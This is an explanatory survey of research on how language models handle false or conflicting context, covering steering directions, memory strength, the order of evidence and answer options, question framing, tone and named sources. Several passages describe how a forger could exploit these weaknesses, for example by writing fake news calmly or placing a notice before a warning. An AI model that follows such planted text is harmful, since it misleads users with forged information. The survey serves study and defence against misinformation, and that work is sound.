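More recent work often changes a model's internal numbers directly instead of looking for individual heads. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, wrote pairs of short contexts that contained the same false answer. For a question about which continent Elkhorn Ridge is on (Antarctica), one context stated that the ridge is in the Americas "according to records", and the other mentioned the Americas only as a source of heirloom seeds. The average difference between a model's internal numbers for the two kinds of context gives a direction from contexts that answer the question to contexts that are irrelevant to it.

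The test questions were ones where each model knew the true answer but abandoned it when it saw a false sentence. Adding 30 times this direction at the tokens of the false answer brought the true answer back in up to 66% of cases for Gemma2-2B, nearly three quarters for T5Gemma-2B and 25% for OLMo-2-1B, on a set of questions called PopQA. (Part of T5Gemma, like UnifiedQA, reads its input in both directions, so the causal mask isn't to blame here either.)

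Increasing copying from the context was easier than restoring recall. When the context was vague and the models would normally have ignored it, subtracting three times the direction at the subject, the false answer or the last token increased copying, and the text stayed fluent. Restoring recall worked only at the false answer and made the text much less fluent. Farahani and colleagues conclude that the model has already selected the context's answer by the last token.

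This asymmetry would help explain why false text influences a model so strongly, but the prompt may have created part of the asymmetry. The prompt instructed the models to copy the exact answer from the context if there was one, and to use their own knowledge only if there wasn't. All three models are also very small, and the effects were much weaker in OLMo than in the other two.

Farahani and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Julian Minder and colleagues, who trained models to choose between context and prior knowledge and found a single direction in one layer that controlled which of the two a model relied on. This doesn't establish that every model has such a direction, because these models were trained to make exactly this choice.

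### When does the learned answer survive?

If recall competes with copying, a model should be harder to mislead about facts it has learned well. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, tested this on six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. They asked each question in seven different wordings, without any evidence, and grouped the answers that agreed. Memory strength is then

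S = Σ (n_i / 7) ln(n_i / 7)

where n_i is the number of answers in group i. If all seven agree, S is 0, the maximum. One dissenting answer gives −0.41, and seven different answers give −1.95. The study's "high" group runs from −0.25 to 0, so it contains only questions on which all seven answers agreed. The score measures consistency, not accuracy, and a model that always gives the same wrong answer gets a 0 too.

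Next, the researchers had ChatGPT write a short statement supporting a different answer. Each model saw the statement and the question, then chose between its own earlier answer, the statement's answer and "Uncertain". The researchers measured faithfulness to the context by the share of times a model made each choice. They counted a high share for the statement's answer as success, because they were studying systems that give models up-to-date information. When the statement is false, however, the same share measures how often the model was misled.

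Every model kept its learned answer more often when its memory was stronger, and the subject also mattered. When given one sentence of contrary evidence, GPT-4 kept its learned answer to 13% of the questions in PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, and to 50% of those in Natural Questions, which mostly concern well-known ones.

Presenting the evidence differently changed these figures a good deal. The table gives the share of Natural Questions on which each model kept its learned answer.

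| Model | One sentence | Same sentence three times | One sentence and two paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 50% | 17% | 11% |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | 26% | 12% | 9% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 19% | 22% | 10% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 7% | 7% | 3% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 3% | 3% | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 | 2% | 0% | 0% |

After one sentence, Claude chose "Uncertain" for 42% of the questions, so its low figures don't mean that it simply believed the evidence. After the paraphrases, it chose "Uncertain" for only 7% and the statement's answer for 93%.

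Paraphrases worked better than added detail, even though they contain no new evidence. Three sentences of supporting detail lowered GPT-4's share only from 49% to 40%, on a slightly smaller set of questions. Repetition may have worked on GPT-4 because more mentions of an answer give a model more places to copy it from. That does not explain why, for most of the models, three identical sentences worked less well than three different ones. Different wordings may look more like separate sources, though the experiment did not test that.

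The effect of memory strength doesn't appear in every study. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found that certainty about the learned answer hardly mattered in four of five models. These models followed the context 97% to 100% of the time when they were least certain, and 94% to 99% when they were most certain. The results may not conflict as much as they seem to, since memory can make little difference in a model that almost always follows the context. LLaMA2-7B was already close to that point. Li, Zhou and colleagues also used a multiple-choice format, which presented the learned answer to the model again as an option, though they cite earlier work in which free answers agreed with multiple-choice answers 92% to 96% of the time for three of their models.

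*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) is the widest survey, covering 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters. A typical prompt was "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". In all the model families, the learned answer and the false one from the prompt separated clearly only in the second half of the layers, much as in GPT-2. Larger models gave the learned answer more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and use of memory (1 would be a perfect match). Some small models followed the prompt only because they had no learned answer to give. The smaller Pythia models, for example, couldn't name the author of a single book in the test even without a false sentence.

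Assistant training had no consistent effect on how often models gave the learned answer. Compared with the base models, it made that answer 13 percentage points less common in the Qwen3 family and 21 points more common in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3. Even within one model, replacing the plain question with openings such as "Of course, the capital of Poland is" changed the share of learned answers by 80 points or more in the most extreme case. A model's reliance on its context therefore has no fixed level that a single test could measure.

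### From a sentence to an article

A news article gives a model much more to work with than "The capital of Poland is London". Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, compared a one-sentence falsehood with a paragraph that supports the same falsehood. Gemma-2b, a small base model, answered 78% of questions correctly with no conflict, 11% after the false sentence and 0.2% after the paragraph. LLaMA3-8B did almost exactly the same. (Whether fabricated evidence persuades leading chatbots as easily is a separate matter.)

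Length alone doesn't explain the difference. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the false sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens, the context's answer became more probable in all 31 models. When they instead kept the sentence and added unrelated text about plant cells after it, the effect varied by model. The share of false answers rose from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B but fell in many Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models, by up to 39 percentage points.

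Attention heads can also respond differently to a conflicting paragraph than to a conflicting sentence. Li, Chen and Tong ranked Gemma's attention heads by their effect on one-sentence conflicts. Two of the top four had the opposite effect on paragraphs. Switching off one of those two raised the probability of the context's answer by 0.13 after a sentence but lowered it by 0.17 after a paragraph. So classifying heads as "context heads" or "memory heads" from their effect on short sentences can give the wrong result for longer texts.

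The effects of altering several attention heads also do not simply add up. After a false paragraph, the learned answer had a probability of 0.03. Altering the most useful head raised this to 0.12 and altering the top three raised it to 0.24, but altering ten brought it back down to 0.14. Altering the earlier heads changed the input to the later ones, and some of the later heads no longer had the same function.

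To get around this, the researchers ran the model twice. They recorded the output of a few selected heads on the first run and added scaled versions of it on the second. Gemma's accuracy after a false paragraph rose from 0.2% to 73%, close to its 78% with no conflict. Instructing Gemma to answer from memory achieved only 10.5%. The learned facts were evidently still retrievable while the model was giving false answers. But running the model twice favours learned answers even when they are out of date.

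All these experiments measure which of two short answers a model gives, when one of them is printed in the context. Accepting an article can also require believing that one event caused another or that a witness is reliable, and the article may never state such conclusions in words that a model could copy. The posts in the rumour experiment by Hu and colleagues, for example, contained no false sentence to copy. News also tends to concern events after a model's training. A model may know a good deal that makes such a story unlikely, but it has no single learned answer, like "Paris", that contradicts it.

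## Does the order of the material change what a model accepts?

Suppose an assistant's context contains both the forged notice about the university's new bank account and a genuine message from the university warning that such notices are fake. The user asks where to send the fees. If the model's answer changes when the two messages are swapped, something other than their content is affecting it.

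The argument from probable continuations doesn't by itself predict that order matters. In the worked example with reliable authors and fabricators, Bayes' rule multiplies the evidence from all the sentences, and a product is the same in any order. If one sentence is false and four are true, the probability of a fabricator is the same whether the false sentence comes first or last. Order should matter only when it carries information, as it often does in the news, where corrections follow the stories they correct. Any further effect has to come from the model's design or its training.

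### What the causal mask predicts

The causal mask is one possible source. Let h_i be the list of numbers that a model computes for the token at position i. Under the mask,

h_i = f(x_1, …, x_i)

so nothing after position i can change h_i. If the warning comes first, the numbers for "new account" in the notice can already reflect the fact that such notices are fake. If the notice comes first, they can't.

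| | Warning first | Notice first |
|---|---|---|
| The notice's tokens can draw on the warning | Yes | No |
| The warning's tokens can draw on the notice | No | Yes |
| The answer's tokens can draw on both | Yes | Yes |

The mask seems to favor putting the warning first, since the model then never processes the notice without it. If the notice comes first, it can affect how the model processes the warning, and a forger might add a line saying that any message calling the notice a fraud is itself a fraud. But the last text is closest to the answer, which may give it extra weight. So the mask is a reason to expect the two orders to produce different answers, but it doesn't show which order is safer.

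### Remembering the beginning and the end

People who memorize a list tend to do best on the items at the beginning (the primacy effect) and at the end (the recency effect). In 2023, Liu and colleagues reported a similar pattern in language models, which were less accurate when the information they needed was near the middle of a long context.

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, tried to produce this pattern by training two sizes of GPT-2 and a small Llama model on lists of 64 random nouns. When the task was to repeat the whole list in any order, the models recalled nearly everything but tended to start from the beginning. When the task was to repeat only the last one to seven words, they did best on the words nearest the end. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks at once were worst at recalling words from the middle of the list, while the Llama model still recalled almost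 every word.

The researchers then gave the whole-list task to a recurrent network, which processes a list one item at a time and carries forward a running summary. It recalled the beginning of the list almost perfectly and usually began its recall there. They also tested T5, whose encoder processes the input in both directions. It recalled all positions about equally well and was about equally likely to start from any of them. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the primacy effect may largely come from autoregressive design.

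However, T5 also writes its output one token at a time. The relevant difference is in how it processes its input, so the result is evidence about reading in one direction and provides little evidence about next-token prediction itself. Other differences between the two networks might also contribute. The training task had a large effect too. GPT-2 had the same causal mask throughout, but it favoured the beginning of the list after one kind of training and the end after another.

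In GPT-2, the primacy effect seems to depend on attention sinks. In many models, some attention heads give most of their weight to the first token of the input, even when that token means very little. When Salvatore and colleagues disrupted the layers where this was strongest, the primacy effect disappeared and GPT-2 recalled less of the list overall, though its recall of the last few words hardly changed.

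Neither effect requires attention. In *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) tested two Mamba models, which have no attention heads and instead update a fixed-size memory after each token. The models received a list of 8 to 128 statements such as "Mike likes Sara", then had to complete one of them. Accuracy was highest for statements at the beginning and end of the list. Part of the memory retained early material unusually long, and when the researchers stopped the first statement from persisting there, recall of it fell sharply. The same intervention on randomly chosen parts made little difference. Mamba still processes text from start to finish, so the result fits the idea that one-way reading produces primacy.

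The advantage of the last position was easier to disrupt. When Airlangga and colleagues inserted random tokens between the list and the question, accuracy fell, especially for statements at the end of the list. If the same happens with news articles, a correction at the end of one article may lose its advantage when several search results follow it.

All of these tasks test recall, which matters in a long context because a model can't use a correction it has lost track of. But a model that recalls both the forged notice and the warning perfectly still has to decide which to accept, and testing that decision requires a different kind of experiment.

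### Why a test needs both orders

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model accepts a claim in 60% of trials when the claim comes before a competing one, and in 40% when it comes after. The average is 50%. The position effect is half the difference:

(60 − 40) / 2 = 10 percentage points

The claim's acceptance rate is 10 points above the average when the claim comes first and 10 points below it when the claim comes second. A researcher who tested only with the claim first would report a rate of 60% and couldn't tell how much of that was due to the claim's position.

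Testing only one order can even lead a researcher to rank two claims wrongly. Suppose the model accepts a second claim in 65% of trials when it comes first and in 45% when it comes second, for an average of 55%. This claim is the more persuasive of the two, but if the researcher always puts it second, it scores 45% against the other's 60% and looks much less persuasive.

Swapping the order still leaves another problem, because a model may simply prefer some words to others. Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, dealt with this in a test of Gemma 4-e4b, a small model from Google. Each prompt contained two short texts that recommended different terms from project management, for example "Agile" and "Waterfall", and a question about which to use. One text was an older official guideline and the other a newer team update. Fitch ran four versions of each prompt:

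| Version | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guideline: Agile | Update: Waterfall |
| 2 | Update: Waterfall | Guideline: Agile |
| 3 | Guideline: Waterfall | Update: Agile |
| 4 | Update: Agile | Guideline: Waterfall |

Let e be the log-odds of "Waterfall" against "Agile" in each version. The position effect is then

(e_1 − e_2 − e_3 + e_4) / 4

"Waterfall" comes second in versions 1 and 4 and first in versions 2 and 3, so a negative result means the model favours whatever comes first. A general preference for the word "Waterfall" adds the same amount to all four numbers, so it cancels out. A preference for updates over guidelines also cancels out. In a pilot experiment without this swapping, word preferences alone produced a false effect of 1.58 nats, about six times the position effect Fitch measured in the cleanest version of the main experiment.

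Gemma favoured the first text in all ten kinds of prompt that Fitch tried, but the size of the effect ranged from 0.172 to 0.884 nats. If the two answers were otherwise equally likely, this effect would give the first a probability of between 54% and 71%. Only the wording around the disagreement changed between prompts, so a developer who measures the effect with one prompt can't assume it will be the same size with another.

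Many of the prompts contained phrases such as "is Agile", which the heads that copy from earlier text could pick up. Removing this phrase made the effect larger under neutral headings (0.884 nats, up from 0.485) and made no detectable difference under headings that named the guideline and the update, so simple copying of the phrase probably doesn't explain the effect. The effect was strongest when the two texts were identical apart from the answer. Similarly, Mamba recalled the middle of a list less well when every statement used the same verb. Perhaps position matters more when a model has little else to tell the items apart, though Fitch cautions that the design doesn't fully separate the effect of identical wording from that of averaging over more versions.

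In the cleanest comparison, wording that presented the texts as a guideline and an update had an effect of 1.054 nats, and position had an effect of 0.265 nats. The wording effect would raise a probability from 50% to 74%, while the position effect would raise it to 57%. The experiment used only 13 pairs of terms. Neither term in a pair was true or false, so the results show which text Gemma followed but not whether position would lead it to accept a falsehood.

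### Conflicting documents in both orders

Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, collected 1,635 controversial questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and about nine web passages for each, with both sides represented. The models, which included Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, saw the passages without web addresses or dates. They gave more weight to passages at the beginning than to those at the end.

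Asking a model what influenced it is unlikely to expose the problem. Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which passage would change its answer most if it were missing, then removed each passage in turn to check. The model named the right passage for only 26% of the questions, compared with about 11% for picking at random from nine passages.

*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* measures the advantage of the first position. The 2026 paper uses Shapley values to divide the influence on an answer among the pieces of evidence, crediting each with its average contribution across different combinations of the others. In one type of conflict with four pieces of evidence, equal shares would be 25% each. After the researchers shuffled the evidence, the piece in first position still had 59% of the influence in Llama-3.1-8B and 55% in OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B. Shuffling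 once gives the advantage to a different document. To cancel it, a developer would have to run the model on several orders and average the results.

Few of these experiments pair a true document with a false one. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) come closer in *The SMeL Test*. They invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, and wrote documents about them in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction. In one example, the encyclopedia gives an agency's annual budget as $11 billion and the story gives $9.5 billion. Because the agency doesn't exist, a model has no learned answer and must choose between the sources. The prompt told models to discard untrustworthy sources, but in trials that paired the encyclopedia with fan fiction, GPT-4o failed to give the encyclopedia's figure 24% of the time. o3, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before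 answering, failed 3% of the time. Showing a model such a pair in both orders would directly test whether position affects which source it accepts.

*Tampered ML* (2026) applies the same idea to a harder judgement and newer models. A model sees an original piece of machine learning research next to a version with a planted flaw in its method, and has to choose between them. The models often chose the original in one order but not in the other. When a model succeeded in only one order, a second model checked whether its explanation identified the flaw. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, had one of the most visible position effects, but its explanation identified the flaw in 92% of these cases. The model could evidently find these flaws and was not just guessing, but whether it acted on them depended partly on the order.

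Writing out its reasoning may make a model less sensitive to order. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) placed the same piece of evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth among ten items, with neutral text in the other places. It then subtracted the average stated belief for the three later positions from that for the first. This difference fell by 0.49 decibels when Qwen3 reasoned in writing, and by 0.45 in a model with further reinforcement learning. On the usual scale, 10 decibels multiply the odds by ten, so these reductions change the odds by only 11% or 12%. The Qwen3 result is quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.96 decibels.

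None of these studies compares an explicit warning before a false passage with the same warning after it, so they don't directly test the prediction about the university's message. The closest evidence is a failure Ahdritz and Kleiman noticed in Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. While planning a summary, the model wrote that fan fiction is not a factual source and that it should use the story with caution. It then drafted a sentence about possible grants and named a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that appeared only in the story. The researchers saw this repeatedly, and the model seemed to lose track of its own warnings as its reasoning went on. A warning at the start may therefore not be enough for a long task. Repeating it just before the answer might help, but their experiment doesn't test that.

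### Good qualities first or bad qualities first

In 1946 the psychologist Solomon Asch used lists of adjectives to describe people and found that the early words had more influence on his participants' impressions. Hämäläinen (2025), in *On Psychology of AI*, tried a version of this on three chatbots, using 200 pairs of job candidates. Both candidates in a pair had the same three good qualities and three bad ones, but one description began with the good ones and the other with the bad.

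When GPT-4o was shown two candidates together, with the same characteristics listed in a different order, it chose the one whose good qualities came first in 65.5% of pairs and the other in 31%. Gemini 1.5 Flash chose each equally often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to choose every time, pointing out that the candidates had the same characteristics, which is arguably the best answer.

Hämäläinen then had the models rate each candidate separately from 1 to 5. GPT-4o and Claude usually gave both members of a pair the same score. When the scores differed, all three models more often preferred the candidate whose good qualities came last:

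| Model | Higher score with good qualities first | Higher score with good qualities last | Same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.5% | 23% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.5% | 59% | 39.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5% | 17.5% | 77.5% |

GPT-4o favoured early information when it chose between candidates it saw together, but late information when it gave ratings, even though the adjectives were the same. A fixed preference for the beginning or the end can't explain both results. Hämäläinen suggests that training to predict the next token may lead models to give more weight to nearby words, which could explain the ratings but not the choices.

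Nothing in these descriptions is false, and their order doesn't change what the words mean. In other cases, a series of accurate posts can suggest a false story when their order implies that one event caused another. In a long conversation, earlier material also affects what the model says before later material appears.

### The order of the possible answers

Some experiments keep the evidence fixed and change only the order of the answer choices. The effect of this change is easy to confuse with the effect of reordering the evidence, because both are called position bias.

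In their main experiments on memory strength, Li and colleagues always listed a model's learned answer before the contrary one. In an additional test, they reversed the order. The table gives the share of questions on which each model kept its learned answer after one contrary sentence.

| Model | Natural Questions, learned answer first | Natural Questions, contrary answer first | PopQA, learned answer first | PopQA, contrary answer first |
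|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 50% | 49% | 13% | 21% |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | 26% | 41% | 8% | 19% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 19% | 34% | 3% | 6% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 7% | 22% | 0.4% | 59% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 3% | 19% | 1% | 6% |
| Claude 3.5 | 2% | 5% | 0.7% | 0.4% |

Most of the models were more likely to choose an answer when it came later in the list, whereas Gemma favored the first text. The most extreme case was LLaMA2-7B on PopQA. It kept its learned answer less often than any other model when that answer came first, which made it look the easiest to mislead, but more often than any other model when the contrary answer came first. By the half-difference formula, its position effect is about 29 percentage points.

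Li and colleagues' conclusions about paraphrases and memory strength hold in either order, but rearranging the options can greatly change the absolute figures for how easily a model accepts false text.

Order also affects attempts to detect misinformation. In *Leveraging LLMs for Identifying types of Misinformation on Reddit*, Ramesh, Gursale and colleagues asked three small open-weight models to sort Reddit posts into true content, satire, misleading content and imposter content. They listed the four labels in all 24 possible orders. The Llama and Gemma models gave more weight to labels at the beginning and end of the list, while Mistral favoured the middle.

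With a plain instruction and no examples, accuracy was 27% for Llama, 46% for Gemma and 40% for Mistral. The four types of post were about equally common, so guessing would score about 25%. Llama could hardly tell the types apart, so the position of the labels may have been one of the few things that influenced its choice. Ramesh and colleagues did not change the order of any evidence, so their result concerns how a model picks a label, not how a false post persuades it.

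More capable chatbots can be almost unaffected by this. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tried to steer Claude 4.1 Opus, ChatGPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro towards option B on medical questions. Claude's accuracy was 86% in the normal version, 86% when B was the right answer and 90% when B was wrong. ChatGPT's was 93%, 92% and 94%. Gemini's accuracy varied more, falling from 87% to 80% when B was right and rising to 97% when B was wrong, which is the opposite of what a preference for B would produce.

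These chatbots could already answer most of the questions correctly before anyone tried to steer them. The choice in *Tampered ML* is harder, because both versions of the research look plausible and the flaw takes some work to find. Li and colleagues' results fit this explanation, at least for GPT-4. The order of the options affected its answers about the more obscure subjects in PopQA, but not about the well-known ones in Natural Questions. Order probably matters most when a model has no strong reason to prefer one answer, which can easily happen when it reads a convincing false report about a recent event.

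## Do wording, tone and the named source change what a model accepts?

In Fitch's test of Gemma 4, presenting the two texts as a guideline and an update had about four times as much effect as their order. That is an example of framing, a change in wording, tone or attribution that leaves the reported facts the same. A forger could write the notice about the university's bank account in a calm or an alarming tone, and sign it as the finance office or leave it unsigned. The user could ask "Has the account changed?" or "The account has changed, right?"

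Some of these cues are legitimate evidence. It is sensible to trust the finance office more than an anonymous post, so a model isn't necessarily wrong to change its judgement when the source changes. To show that such cues make a model less accurate, a researcher needs questions with known answers and, if the task is to spot fake news, real news for comparison.

### The wording of the question

*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open-weight models (3.8 to 70 billion parameters) on cases from law, finance and medicine. In one case, a user wants to sue a national chain whose local shop has closed, and the model must choose a legal category. The right answer is "courts", and "consumer" is one of the wrong ones. A neutral question only lists the options. A slanted question names one of them ("Is this a consumer question?"), while a slanted premise points to a detail that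 favours an option, such as the user's dissatisfaction with the shop.

On neutral multiple-choice questions, the models were right 55% to 62% of the time. Averaging the nine models' scores on the slanted ones gives:

| What has a slant | Accuracy, slanted towards the right answer | Accuracy, slanted towards a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 80% | 44% |
| Premise only | 80% | 74% |
| Both | 82% | 47% |

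Most of the loss in accuracy came from the suggestion in the question. When the question named a wrong option instead of the right one, Mistral 7B's accuracy fell from 88% to 28%, but Llama 3.1 70B's fell only from 67% to 61%. Within each family, the larger models were less affected by a wrong suggestion. Experts had settled the right answers in advance, so these drops are losses of accuracy and not just changes of opinion.

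The models did better with a premise that favoured a wrong answer than with a neutral question. In the published examples the premises are true details of the case, so they may have helped the models despite favouring a wrong answer. The result doesn't show that a false premise would be harmless, and a question about something that doesn't exist is a different problem.

A model might also follow a slanted question simply because it tends to say yes. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2026), in *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models*, treat this as a separate bias, towards agreeing with whatever statement the prompt contains. To measure it, a researcher can ask about a claim and about its opposite. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model agrees with a claim in 70% of trials and with the opposite claim in 50%. If the tendency to say yes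 adds the same amount to both, it is

(70 + 50 − 100) / 2 = 10 percentage points

and the model's support for the claim, without that tendency, is 60%.

Kim and colleagues included such reversals ("This is not a courts question, correct?") in a yes-or-no version of the test. Most of the models did better when the right answer was yes, which fits a tendency to agree. Their average accuracy was 52% to 61%, while guessing would score 50%. No model answered every yes-or-no version of even one case correctly, but that standard is very strict because each case had at least 54 versions. A model with a 95% chance of getting each version right, independently of the others, would get all 54 right in only about 6% of cases.

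The models could also answer in only a few words, so they couldn't reason first or object to the question. In another test, GPT-4.1 mini controlled a simulated household robot, and the effect was much smaller. The robot completed 58% of the work when the instruction was biased in the right direction, 53% when it was biased in the wrong direction and 56% when it was neutral.

Khatun and Brown (2023), in *Reliability Check*, asked text-davinci-003, a model in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series, about each of 1,268 statements in four ways. Compared with a plain "Is this true?", the other three wordings changed the yes-or-no answer 6.2% of the time. In a University of Waterloo press article about the experiment, *Large language models validate misinformation, research finds*, Khatun says that adding "I think" made the model more likely to agree with a statement even when it was false.

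The error counts don't support this as a general rule. On roughly 650 statements with a known truth value, the model made 95 errors with "Is this true?" and 75 with "I think". Errors fell from 50 to 30 on conspiracy theories, misconceptions and stereotypes, most of which are false, but rose from 7 to 19 on plain facts. But when the model could answer in full sentences, it often deferred to a user who said "I think", for example by calling the matter subjective. The press account may describe those answers better.

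The wording that produced the fewest errors (60) addressed the model as "a rational being who believes in scientific knowledge". But with this wording, errors on plain facts rose from 7 to 12, and the model sometimes answered that there was no evidence for a true statement, even though it had given that evidence under another wording.

### The tone of the text

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, found that dramatic wording can make a model rate a headline as more misleading. For each of 30 real and 30 invented events, they wrote a plain Chinese headline and versions with a negative verb (as an English headline might use "plunge" for "fall"), emotional wording with an approximate number, or a positive slant. Four recent Chinese models rated, on five-point scales, how misleading each headline was and how severe the event was. The table gives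 the change in each rating from the plain headline.

| Model | Misleading: negative verb | Severity: emotional wording | Severity: positive slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | +1.06 | +0.65 | −0.47 |
| Dots3-note-preview | +0.85 | +0.88 | −0.52 |
| MiMo-v2.5-pro | +0.70 | +0.76 | −0.47 |
| LongCat-2.0 | +0.33 | +0.71 | −0.34 |

Every model rated the negative headlines as more misleading than the plain ones, and the emotional headlines had a similar effect. The models also rated manipulative headlines from real outlets as more misleading than objective headlines about the same events. Twenty human raters did too, by a margin of 0.76 points.

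The emotional headlines led the models to rate the events as more severe, even though the models also rated those headlines as more misleading. When Zhou and Zhang supplied the article along with the headline, the effect on severity shrank by 54% to 80%, depending on the model.

These are all changes in judgement. A model may well be correct to call a loaded headline more misleading. Its severity score for the same event shouldn't rise when the headline changes, but there is no correct score to calculate an error rate from. The comparison also lacks confidence intervals, and the emotional headlines changed the numbers as well as the tone. The practical risk is for programs that sort news by headline alone. Among 63,926 headlines from three Chinese outlets, the share that used suspense, threats or several manipulative devices at once ranged from 7% at Xinhua to 17% at Jingchu Net.

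To find out whether tone costs accuracy, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026), in *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, had a language model rewrite articles in a positive, negative or neutral tone without changing any facts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then judged whether each article was real or fake. One of their test sets came from GossipCop, a collection of mostly celebrity news, and contained 792 real and 792 fake articles. With equal numbers of each,

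accuracy = 50% + (h − f) / 2

where h is the share of the fake articles that the model calls fake, and f is the share of the real ones that it calls fake. If a change of tone raises h and f by the same amount, the model's verdicts change but its accuracy doesn't. Converting the published counts into percentages gives:

| Version | Fake articles judged fake (h) | Real articles judged fake (f) | Accuracy |
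|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34% | 20% | 57% |
| Positive | 55% | 51% | 52% |
| Negative | 64% | 54% | 55% |
| Neutral | 25% | 20% | 52% |

Rewriting articles in an emotional tone, whether positive or negative, made Llama much more likely to label both real and fake articles as fake. It caught more of the fakes but rejected more than half of the real articles. Neutral rewriting led Llama to accept more of the fakes and made almost no difference to the real articles. Accuracy fell by only 2 to 5 percentage points, largely because Llama was not much better than chance before the rewriting.

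A forger could exploit this by writing calmly. When fake articles that Llama had originally caught were rewritten in a neutral tone, it accepted 48% of them as real. Tahmasebi and colleagues suggest that models associate a neutral tone with news agencies and an emotional one with fake news. That fits the earlier argument that a model uses a text's style to estimate what kind of author wrote it. If so, relying on style could help a model reject emotional fake news but also lead it to accept fake news written calmly.

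Sensitivity to tone doesn't depend on next-token prediction, though. The researchers also tested RoBERTa, which reads text in both directions and which they had trained on labelled news. In a set of political stories, they rewrote the real articles in a negative tone and the fake ones in a positive tone. RoBERTa's score (macro-F1, which averages performance on real and fake articles) fell from 81 to 60, while Llama's fell only from 73 to 68. RoBERTa had probably learned from the labelled examples to use tone as a clue.

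Rewriting the articles sometimes changed their facts. An expert compared ten articles in each tone with the originals and found the facts intact in all ten neutral versions but only seven of the negative ones, mostly because the rewriting had altered quotations. The results for neutral articles are therefore more reliable.

Newer models can also be too suspicious of true stories. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, gave four models 1,421 real entertainment stories and 379 real hard-news stories, also from GossipCop. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly called 17.5% of the entertainment stories fake, compared with 7.4% of the hard news. GPT-5.2 did so for 20.9% and 12.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made few such errors and showed no comparable difference between the two kinds of story.

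Lai had 50 of the entertainment stories rewritten as hard news to test whether tone explained the errors. DeepSeek called 10% of them fake both before and after, while GPT-5.2 went from 22% to 32%. This agrees with the GossipCop table above, where neutral rewriting left the errors on real articles at 20%. An emotional tone can lead a model to call a true story fake, but removing it doesn't necessarily correct the error when other features of the story also contribute. In a sample of 85 errors, the models' explanations often described claims about private life as impossible to verify, or entertainment journalism as unreliable in general.

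DeepSeek also changed its answer on 94 of the 249 entertainment stories it had wrongly called fake when Lai repeated the question, even at a temperature of 0, which should make answers nearly repeatable. In a before-and-after test of a new prompt, such changes could easily look like an improvement, so Lai looked for corrections only among the 155 stories that DeepSeek still called fake. Telling the model that it was an entertainment fact-checker corrected 77 of these, and the share of fake stories it caught did not fall (51% before, 54% after). The same prompt corrected only 3 of 33 errors by GPT-5.2.

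### The named source

The SMeL Test by Ahdritz and Kleiman measures whether models check where a claim comes from, as media literacy courses teach people to do. Its invented documents imitate seven kinds of source: Encyclopaedia Britannica, the New York Times, Wikipedia, Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, fan fiction, and rambling text with no author. Each document comes with a web address or a note that the source is unknown.

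Suppose the question is an agency's annual budget, and the only document that mentions it is a piece of fan fiction. A media-literate reader would answer "I don't know". If an encyclopedia gave a different figure, the reader would use that one, and would leave the story out of a factual summary altogether. Ahdritz and Kleiman counted how often models fell short of this, despite the instruction to discard untrustworthy sources:

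| Model | Only fan fiction has the answer | Fan fiction contradicts Britannica | Summary from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% | 7% | 7% |
| o4-mini | 97% | 2% | 34% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 3% | 49% |

The models could clearly tell the sources apart. Given a choice, o3 nearly always used the encyclopedia, but it almost never refused to answer when the story was the only source. In that case it had no other figure to copy or to recall from training, so its only alternative to using the story was to follow the instruction to abstain. Writing summaries is closer to ordinary use, and o3 included material from the story in about half of them.

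The models were worse at leaving out Reddit than fan fiction. When the prompt asked for summaries of Britannica and Reddit text that used only trustworthy sources, all four models used information from Reddit at least 57% of the time. This is a less clear error than using fan fiction, since forum posts are often true.

Ahdritz and Kleiman also used 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, and made the two articles in each pair disagree on an added detail, such as the colour of somebody's shirt. GPT-4o failed to give the Reuters version 29% of the time and Gemini 24%. In most of its failures, Gemini answered "I don't know" instead of accepting the false version. Its explanations usually identified Reuters as more trustworthy, but it still declined to choose.

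The SMeL Test can't separate the effect of a source's name from the effect of its style, because a story on a fan-fiction site has a fan-fiction address and also reads like fiction. Separating the two requires putting different names on the same text, or on equally plausible facts, as *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) does when it compares newspapers, government sources and social media.

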